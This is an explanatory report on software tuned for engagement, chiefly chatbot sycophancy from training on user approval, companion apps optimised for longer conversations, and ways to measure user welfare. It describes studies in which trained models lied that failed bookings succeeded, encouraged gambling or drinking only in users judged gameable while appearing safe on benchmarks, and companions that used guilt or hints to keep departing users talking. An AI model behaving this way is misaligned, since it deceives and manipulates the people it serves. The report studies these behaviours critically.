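They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the café example at w = 0.6, a penalty of 0.1 on the flattering reply would keep flattery at its original 20 percent. Software that reliably recognises such agreement is hard to build, because a reply can endorse a view by what it leaves out.

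*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also offers evidence from real user ratings, though for a different chatbot, Claude. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers used software to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as ones in which Claude confirmed a persecution story or wrote someone's romantic messages word for word. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among the conversations users rated, those flagged as moderate or severe got a thumbs-up more often than average.

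People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and the software flagged potential rather than actual harm. A few users did later say they regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A rating given before the message was sent could not have reflected their regret.

### Simulated users who could be gamed

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested where training on user ratings might lead. The researchers trained a small open model from Meta, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained on both, and repeated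 the process with the new model.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip or a table with a tool that always failed, but users couldn't see the failure. They gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of booking. In another, users described struggling with a habit such as gambling or drinking and rewarded replies that encouraged the habit. The original model gave almost entirely appropriate advice in both settings, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training.

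Not everyone rewards bad advice, so the researchers made only some of the users in the second setting "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2 percent were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else sound advice. It could distinguish them because each conversation began with a short user profile, and gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the researchers removed the hints about gullibility but left other differences between the profiles.

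To see why such a small group matters, suppose most users rate sound advice 8 and encouragement 2, while gameable users rate sound advice 3 and encouragement 9.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7.90 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2.14 |
| Encouragement only for gameable users | 8.02 |

Encouraging everyone would lower ratings sharply, but encouraging only targeted users raises the average by 0.12. An engineer watching the average would see a slight improvement.

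Williams and colleagues tried two main fixes. First, they mixed standard safety data into the training. Even when it made up three quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot instead discouraged people from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising.

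Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reliably reveal the problem either. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. The tests didn't include the kind of user the model had learned to treat differently.

When the researchers let the model write private reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. This is hard to interpret as evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its reply.

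The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful replies and the model can identify those users, but not how many such users exist, because the researchers simulated the users and chose how they behaved. The models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and most conversations lasted only one or two turns.

Williams and colleagues cited a study with real people, by Wen and colleagues, as support. It found that training on feedback made a model better at convincing people of wrong answers without making it more accurate. That support now looks weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the study's code. In one task, the model had to answer questions about a story, but the software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough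 information to answer. The reward model was not given the story at all. Neither model could learn which answers were true, so persuasion was the only thing training could improve.

With the full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the misleading behaviour disappeared. Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the study's settings and didn't repeat the part with human judges. Carroll worked on both papers, and the new result in effect weakens the case for his earlier one. He and his co-authors still consider it clear that training on *user* feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in real products.

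The GPT-4o update supports the simpler part of the simulation's result, that user ratings can push a model towards telling people what they want to hear. Nothing in OpenAI's two accounts suggests that the model singled out vulnerable users, but an A/B test that reported only averages would not have revealed such targeting.

### What flattery does to people

The best evidence on human users comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The most popular verdict on each of these posts was that the poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

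The paper reports that, across all three question sets, models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This seems to mean percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design. The Reddit test was also somewhat artificial. The models could only output a verdict and could not answer "you were both at fault", according to the methods section of an earlier version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

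The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models that included GPT-5 and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The tendency to side with users was therefore widespread, and the April update exaggerated it. Companies have since replaced their leading models, so the 51 percent figure may not hold for the models of late 2026. Running the same Reddit posts through the newer models would be a cheap way to find out whether the tendency has weakened.

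Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a single flattering or critical reply. The table compares people who got flattery with those who got criticism.

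| Outcome | Real conflict, live chat | Imagined conflict, single reply |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +25% | +43% to +62% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −10% | −21% to −28% |

Participants showed willingness to repair by agreeing that they should apologise, do something to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Those in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. In these messages, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read flattery.

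People also preferred the flattering chatbot. After the live chat, they rated its replies 9 percent higher in quality than the critical chatbot's. They trusted its competence 8 percent more and its morals 9 percent more, and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. A company that trained a chatbot on any of these ratings would make it more flattering.

The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The other chatbot told people that they had behaved badly, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise and less fond of the chatbot, rather than from flattery doing the reverse. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments also measured what people intended to do just afterwards, not whether they apologised or used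 the chatbot again. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so a participant who became less willing to apologise may sometimes have been right.

Participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. This bears on whether flattery counts as manipulation, because if people mistake agreement for an independent opinion, they can't discount it as they would a salesman's compliment. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

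The April update is a borderline case under the working definition. Approval is commercially useful to OpenAI, and users had no way of knowing that a new training signal rewarded pleasing them. But much of the flattery was hardly covert, since it was so blatant that people complained about it and mocked it. The subtler agreement that Cheng and colleagues found in ordinary models fits the definition better, although there is no evidence that any company intended it.

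### The state lawsuits

Eight American states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that it abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits rely on consumer protection laws. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, describes them as part of a series of state actions that began with social media. Florida had already sued in June, and there are dozens of private suits.

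These are allegations. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders.

In its own accounts of April 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it trained ChatGPT partly on users' approval and that this probably helped make it too agreeable, which supports part of what the states say. But OpenAI describes the result as a mistake that it reversed within days, while the states allege that it was deliberate. The accounts also don't show that OpenAI trained the model to keep people talking. Internal records of how much weight OpenAI gave to ratings before and after that April would help a court decide whether the result was a mistake or deliberate.

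## Companion chatbots tuned for longer conversations

OpenAI trained its April 2025 update partly on users' approval. Two years earlier, the company Chai Research had published a method for keeping users talking. Its app offers companion chatbots, which play a lasting character and keep up a relationship with the user. With a general assistant, by contrast, the user gets an answer "and the session closes" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining companion chatbot*).

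### Picking the reply most likely to keep someone talking

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, an open language model that is very small by today's standards. They used a version trained further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made the chatbot bland. They then added a reward model to score its replies.

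Paying people to judge millions of replies would have been expensive, so the researchers inferred the judgements from what users did next. In a conversation with N chatbot replies, the last K count as failures and the earlier ones as successes:

label of reply i = 1 if i ≤ N − K, otherwise 0

With K = 1, a reply counts as a success if the user writes back at all. K = 2 worked slightly better in Chai's tests. A second label counts a reply as a failure if the user pressed the button to replace it with another reply (a "retry" in Chai's terms). A third uses star ratings.

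The reward model learns to predict these labels from the recent conversation, while the chatbot itself stays the same. When a user sends a message, the chatbot drafts four replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

A small effect on each reply can add up over a conversation. Chai later said that its conversations averaged roughly 11 replies. If users were equally likely to stop after each reply, the chance of another message would be 10/11, or 90.9 percent. Raising that chance to 92.6 percent would lengthen the average conversation to 13.6 replies, a gain of 24 percent.

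Irvine and colleagues tested three reward models on new users for 30 days, comparing them with the same chatbot without a reward model. The table shows the relative changes.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

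The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so the effects on users are unlikely to be due to chance. The figures are relative increases, so if 10 percent of users would otherwise have still been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to 13 percent.

The version that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. This is likely because people press the retry button when a reply is bad, so avoiding retries improves the chat without prolonging it. The paper's abstract obscures this by attributing a retention increase of over 30 percent to conversations up to 70 percent longer. In the retention test, the version that raised retention by 30 percent lengthened conversations by only 17 percent.

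Star ratings were a weaker guide to what keeps people talking. Of the replies that users rated, 84 percent received the full four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2 percent, which is within the margin of error. Conversation length also depends on factors other than the chatbot's words. Adding a one-second delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3 percent.

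Irvine and colleagues assume that people who talk for longer find the chatbot captivating and enjoy it, but they don't test this. The paper is also unfinished, with "X%" in a few places where a number should be. The trial is still unusually clear evidence, because the company stated its objective, described the software that optimised for it and measured the result.

### What Chai and Meta have disclosed since

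In an undated blog post about the same work, Chai calls retention its "north star metric" and counts anyone who sends at least one message on day 30 as retained. Because retention takes a month to measure, the company uses conversation length as an approximate substitute. In its own trial, however, the version with the longest conversations had the lowest retention of the three. Chai says it was serving over 70 million replies a day, which gave it 14 million retries and 6 million ended conversations to learn from daily.

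Chai was still using the method ten months after the 2023 paper. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe three small models that shared each conversation, with one chosen at random to write each reply. A reward model like the one in the 2023 paper filtered each model's drafts. In a 30-day test, the blend kept users more engaged than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. Lu and colleagues concede that retention may not match what they care about, but they prefer to measure time spent per user.

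More recent disclosures give less detail. Chai's *Applied Research* page lists reward models and reply filtering among the company's methods, and names "monetization and engagement" as the metrics that improve when the AI does. In July 2026, Chai (2026) announced $100 million in yearly revenue. These accounts don't report whether users were better off.

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* paper (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account of a similar effort. It describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, all optimised for engagement. Meta released eight of them to the public between July 2024 and April 2025 and compared each with its predecessor in a seven-day A/B test. Seven did better. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 percent in how much active users did, although the paper doesn't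 say whether the second figure measures minutes, messages or something else.

Meta relied mainly on paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. It also trained models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It decided these predictions were unsafe to optimise directly and used them only to help choose training examples. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so a model trained on those ratings learned to flatter.

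The twelfth version was trained too hard to score well on the reward model. On users' prompts, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old one's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65 percent. But engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent, and emoji use jumped. Meta now treats anything above 65 percent as a warning that the reward model may no longer predict engagement. This rule wouldn't detect a version that raised engagement in ways that users later regretted, and Nie and colleagues report no measure of users' wellbeing.

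### What companions do when users say goodbye

Under Chai's labels, the last reply in a conversation always counts as a failure, however good it was. If a user says she is going to bed and the chatbot wishes her good night, the reward model is trained to associate "good night" with the end of a conversation, and will tend to give a higher score to a reply that hints at a secret.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for replies of this kind. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of real conversations, 11 to 23 percent contained a farewell, and the share was more than half among some groups of the longest conversations. Software can therefore use a farewell as a sign that a user, often a heavily engaged one, is about to leave.

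The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user for four messages, and the researchers then sent a prepared goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". No real user was leaving, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". Two of the researchers read each reply to the goodbye and judged whether it used emotional pressure to keep the user there.

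| App | Replies judged manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37 percent is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit company, lowers the average to 31 percent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which appeared in about a third of the manipulative replies. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, another fifth pressed for an answer, and roughly one in six tempted the user with something they would miss by leaving. In 13 percent, the character tried to restrain the user, for example by grabbing an arm.

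Some of this may be fiction that users wanted. On three of the apps, the researchers chose from popular characters, and on Character.ai users create the characters themselves. Someone who chooses to talk to a jealous vampire may expect him to object when they leave. The averages also depend on which characters were popular, so they don't measure how often a typical user gets such replies.

### Staying without enjoying it

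De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies in a short exchange with a fictional app and rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would want to stop using the app.

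| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Wish to leave the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neediness | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did, and the hint produced more than 14 times as many messages. The hint worked through curiosity. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect of any tactic. Anger helped explain why people wrote more messages but not why they stayed longer, which suggests they were telling the chatbot off. In a sample of people who wrote again, 75 percent repeated that they were leaving and 43 percent replied politely, some reassuring the chatbot as they might a friend.

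The engagement figures therefore include many messages from people trying to leave, such as "I said goodbye". An analyst who saw only message counts would record each of these as a success.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. People who got it were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye, but no more likely to think they would enjoy continuing.

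The study may overstate these effects. The participants said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so they may have been less keen to leave than people who needed to go. The neutral reply also closed the conversation, while "I want to say one more thing" invites a response. Without an ordinary friendly question for comparison, the study can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of saying something that calls for an answer. Even the strongest tactic added less than a minute and a half to the conversation.

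The last column of the table is more worrying. The neediness and restraint tactics made people want to leave the app, so a company that tracked retention would have a reason to remove them. The hint kept people longest and didn't detectably affect their wish to leave, even though they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Software that tried all five tactics and kept whichever scored best on engagement and retention would probably choose the hint.

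### Trained for, or only observed

De Freitas and colleagues show that companion chatbots produce these replies but do not establish why. They list training, developers' instructions and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes. A chatbot could also have picked up clingy farewells from the fiction in its training data, without any company rewarding them.

Comparing the apps doesn't help much. Chai is the only one of the six known to have used a reward model that scores every final reply as a failure, yet it had the lowest rate among the five ordinary companion apps. Its characters or later training may explain this. Flourish's clean record fits the idea that a company's aims shape its chatbot, but one wellness app is weak evidence.

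Irvine and colleagues released their models and data, so researchers could test directly whether training a chatbot for continued conversation can lead it to discourage users from leaving. They could give the 2023 reward model a few hundred goodbyes, each with two possible replies, a plain farewell and one that tries to keep the user talking. If thePleas to keep talking scored higher, that would show the training can have this effect, though not that it did in the apps De Freitas and colleagues studied.

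### Loneliness and wellbeing

A companion that retains its users could still be good for them. De Freitas and a partly different team had earlier found that AI companions eased loneliness, apparently because people felt heard. In one of their studies, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. This is evidence of benefit, but a researcher-built chatbot used for a fixed time each day differs from a commercial one that people use for as long as they like.

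A longer trial found neither benefit nor harm on most measures. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect on their relationships. After one and two weeks, the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others. The chatbot may have encouraged them to seek company, or it may have left them feeling that they lacked it. Because the trial required only ten minutes a day, it is also weak evidence about people who spend hours with a chatbot.

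The best-known trial is a four-week study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Its 981 participants sent over 300,000 messages, about 11 each per day. The researchers randomly varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and whether they discussed personal matters. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. These assignments made little clear difference. But people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it.

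The researchers didn't randomise how much people used the chatbot, so this last result may arise because lonely people talk to it more. Press reports still often present the result as the trial's finding about harm. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial also didn't measure how people would have felt without one.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found lower wellbeing among people who used chatbots for companionship, especially if they used them intensively. But heavier use of chatbots in general went with higher wellbeing, so the purpose may matter more than the amount of use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, reports that sustained companionship use predicts less contact with people, which in turn predicts lower wellbeing. Following the same people over time is an improvement, but the first survey asked for a single main purpose and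 the second had people rate several. Apparent changes in companionship use may therefore partly reflect the new wording.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) is the trial that bears most directly on design. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait, in this case relationship-seeking behaviour towards the user. After repeated use, people with relationship-seeking chatbots were about 6 points more inclined, on a percentage scale, to look for AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later. People who felt more distress at parting from the chatbot also wanted more companionship afterwards. This suggests a loop in which use creates demand, but the result is only a correlation.

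No trial here compared the wellbeing of people using a chatbot tuned for engagement with that of people using the same chatbot without the tuning. Chai compared two such groups in 2023 but recorded only what users did. It could have measured their wellbeing at very little cost by giving both groups a short monthly questionnaire.

### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. To prove a breach of the main ban, in Article 5, an authority must show several things:

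- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It too applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour and the harm is significant.

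An authority could use the farewell experiments to argue that an app changes users' decisions if it hints at secrets whenever they try to leave, since people stay who would otherwise have gone. It would struggle to show that 80 extra seconds are a significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, so the authority might succeed if it could show that thousands of such moments had made someone lose sleep, work or friendships. That evidence would have to come from long-term studies of these effects, and there are hardly any.

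The word "purposefully" creates another difficulty. An authority doesn't have to prove that the company intended harm or aimed to change users' behaviour, because an effect on behaviour is enough. But if a reward model has learned to favour clingy replies that nobody at the company asked for, the company will argue that the technique wasn't purposeful. Internal tests showing that staff knew about the replies and kept them would weaken that argument.

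The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which became law in October 2025, is easier to apply but requires less. It covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). It excludes bots used only for customer service. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break.

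An earlier version of the bill would have required reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Legislators removed this duty before the bill passed, so the law doesn't prohibit a reward model like Chai's or a farewell that plays on guilt. The law's strongest feature may be that it lets injured people sue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this could lead to large damages claims, and lists New York's law as one of the few others enacted by late 2025.

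The proposed Digital Fairness Act could cover more cases, because its general ban on manipulative interfaces would apply even without significant harm. If the final law treats a chatbot's replies as part of its interface, an authority could rely on experiments like those of De Freitas and colleagues without first proving that the chatbot had made anyone's life worse.

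## Measuring whether an optimiser serves its users

The main game and chatbot cases differ in what the software controlled and in how good the evidence is. But in nearly all of them, the company measured what people did and never found out whether those people were better off.

| Case | What the software chose | Objective | Best evidence | Did users know? | Welfare measured? | Who gained and who lost |
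|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic Arts matchmaking | Opponents | Fewest players quitting | Simulation | No live users | No | In the model, strong players on losing streaks won more and their opponents less |
| NetEase team matching | Team-mates and opponents | Players starting another match | Two-week live test | Not reported | No | No breakdown |
| Activision item matching | Other players and map | Item sales | Patent; company denies using it | No known users | No | Not tested |
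| Call of Duty, looser matching | Range of skill in a match | Comparing two matchmakers | One-month randomised test | No | Fun surveys exist, but no published comparison | Best tenth gained; the rest came back less |
| Electronic Arts puzzle game | Starting boards | Rounds played | Six-month randomised test | No | No | More play on average; no breakdown |
| Easier puzzles | Starting boards | Retention | Randomised test of nearly eight weeks | No | No | Most players won more at no cost; past buyers spent more |
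| King's bulk discounts | Prices | Revenue | Randomised test on 14 million players | They saw the prices | No | Buyers got more for their money |
| GPT-4o update | Replies, through training | Several signals, including approval | Company's admission | No | Only instant approval | Unknown |
| Chai | Replies | Longer conversations and fewer retries | 30-day randomised test | Chai published the method | No | Longer chats; effect on users unknown |

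OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings and Activision's surveys about fun come closest to capturing users' own views, but outsiders can't tell from either whether the change left people better off.

A team's good intentions don't show whether its system serves players. Runge says in *Getting ML-Based App Personalization Right* that he was on the team that built the easier-puzzle system, and that the team set itself two ground rules. The system should aim for retention rather than spending, and it should draw in marginal players rather than try to "addict" engaged ones. A studio could follow both rules and still bring back people who would rather have stayed away.

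### What an A/B test leaves out

Suppose a company gives a random half of its users a tuned version of its product. Let E be how much a person uses the product, and W their welfare by their own considered judgement. Two differences matter:

ΔE = average E with the tuning − average E without it

ΔW = average W with the tuning − average W without it

Companies nearly always report only ΔE. The tuning works against users, on average, when ΔE is positive and ΔW is negative. If both are positive, the company and its users both gained, which may well be what happened with the easier puzzles.

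Knowing that heavy users are happier than light ones doesn't help much in judging whether an optimiser serves its users. Suppose keen players play 20 hours a month and rate their welfare at 8 out of 10, while casual players play 5 hours and rate it at 6. Tuning then adds two hours a month for everyone and lowers everyone's rating by a point. Keen players still play more and are still happier, so play and welfare would be positively correlated in a survey, even though the tuning made every player worse off.

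### How more play can mean less welfare

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a company can come into conflict with its users even if it sincerely wants to please them. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it, when the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

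Their model splits a person into an impulsive self and a considered self, and counts only the considered self's preferences as welfare. Suppose a person is playing a puzzle game. While she still wants to play, each level is worth v to her, and she could get W by doing something else with the time. After each level, she wants to go on with probability q. Once she has had enough, further levels are worth nothing to her. But each level also has a probability p of being so tempting that she starts the next one without thinking.

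On average she plays 1/(1 − q) levels that she wants, gaining v − W on each, and then p/(1 − p) levels that she doesn't want, losing W on each. This gives

levels played = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If her welfare would be negative, she foresees this and doesn't open the game. The table uses q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Temptation (p) | Levels played | Unwanted levels | Welfare |
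|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A studio that kept making its levels more tempting would see play rise by 40 percent while the player's welfare fell by 80 percent, and then she would suddenly leave. The studio couldn't see the problem in its session lengths. If it instead made levels that held her interest for longer, raising q to about 0.923 with no temptation, she would also play 13 levels, but her welfare would be 6.5 instead of 2.

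Some temptation can raise welfare in this model, because tempting levels may also be more fun. If v rises with temptation as 1.5 + 0.4p, welfare climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 5 when p reaches 0.75, while play increases over the whole range.

The model assumes that players predict their own behaviour correctly, so the worst a game can do is take away the benefit they got from it. This assumption favours companies, because people who misjudge how long they will play could end up worse off than if they had never installed the game.

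### Asking people what they think

The obvious way to estimate W is to ask users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) did this in an experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, which ran for six months around the 2024 American election. A browser extension gave each person either the normal feed or one of five alternatives, most of which were designed to reduce political hostility. Averaged across the five alternatives, time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 0.37 and 0.2 minutes. People also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and their general wellbeing didn't change.

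The experiment shows that a change can look like an improvement in usage logs even when surveyed users report worse experiences. The new feeds increased time spent on X, but the experiment doesn't establish that the extra time caused the worse experiences.

However, people drop out of repeated surveys. Stray and colleagues got 16,823 responses to their first survey, 5,700 to the second and 3,739 to the third. They found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups. In a game test they could easily differ, because a change that raises retention also changes who is still around to answer.

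Researchers can also ask users about each item instead of the whole experience. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. They asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Users liked the engagement-based selection only slightly more than the most recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site.

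Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by what the user said they wanted. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side and about as much towards opponents as before. A ranking based on stated preferences may therefore serve users by their own judgement without benefiting the public. The pool of tweets was also small, and the engagement-based ranking had selected about half of it.

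A game studio could copy the method by asking a few players after each round whether they want more rounds like that one. Players would probably say yes most often after easy wins, but after a month of mostly easy wins they might regret those answers.

### The price of going without

Economists often value a product by the smallest payment people would accept to give it up. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured this amount among American college students, with real money at stake. Students wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram. On this measure, both apps clearly benefit their users.

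The researchers then asked students to suppose that all participants at their university, themselves included, had to leave the app together. The average TikTok user would *pay* $24 for this to happen, and the average Instagram user $6. About 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users were willing to pay something. Many people therefore use an app they would prefer nobody had, because being the only one without it is worse. The reason they gave most often for staying was the fear of missing out.

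A general dislike of technology doesn't seem to explain the result, because students still placed a large positive value on map apps when asked the same question about them. But only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The group departure also depended on recruiting two thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram study thought it had only about a 45 percent chance of happening.

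Team games could create the same trap. A player who logs in every evening because her team needs her would demand a lot of money to quit alone, but might be relieved if the whole team took a month off.

Either price is for the whole product, but an optimiser usually changes only part of it. To value the tuning, a company would have to compare the prices people ask with and without it. Even then, a higher price could mean that the tuned version is better or that it is harder to give up.

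### Limits people set for themselves

A limit that people set in advance shows what they wanted before they were tempted. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults that focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random group could set daily limits for each app, starting the next day, and their phones blocked the app once they reached the limit. Without being paid to do so, 89 percent used the feature. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks, and its members valued three more weeks of access to the feature at $4.20 on average.

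The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people used the apps 56 minutes less per day, and more than three weeks after the payments stopped they were still using them 12 minutes less than the control group. Using an app today therefore makes people use it more later, which magnifies lapses of self-control. In an economic model that combines the two results, self-control problems account for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day.

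That estimate depends on the model's assumptions. The surveys also guided people through choosing limits that matched their ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues think that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. Limits can reveal only the problems that people know they have. *Digital Addiction* (2021), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the control group repeatedly underestimated its future use by about 4 percent. Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that people see temptation coming is therefore nearly, but not exactly, right.

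A studio could let everyone in an A/B test set limits on their own play. If players with the tuned version set more or stricter limits than the others, at least some of their extra play was probably unwanted.

### Telling people what the software does

If a system serves its users, it should usually keep working after they learn what it does. A studio could tell one group of players that its puzzles get easier after a week in which they play little, tell another group nothing, and compare how much the two groups play. If the informed players play as much as the others, the studio didn't need to keep the adjustment secret.

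The test can flag harmless effects that depend on secrecy, such as the satisfaction of a win that the game made easier. It can also miss harmful effects that survive disclosure, such as those of flattery, which persisted when Cheng and colleagues told people that an AI had written it.

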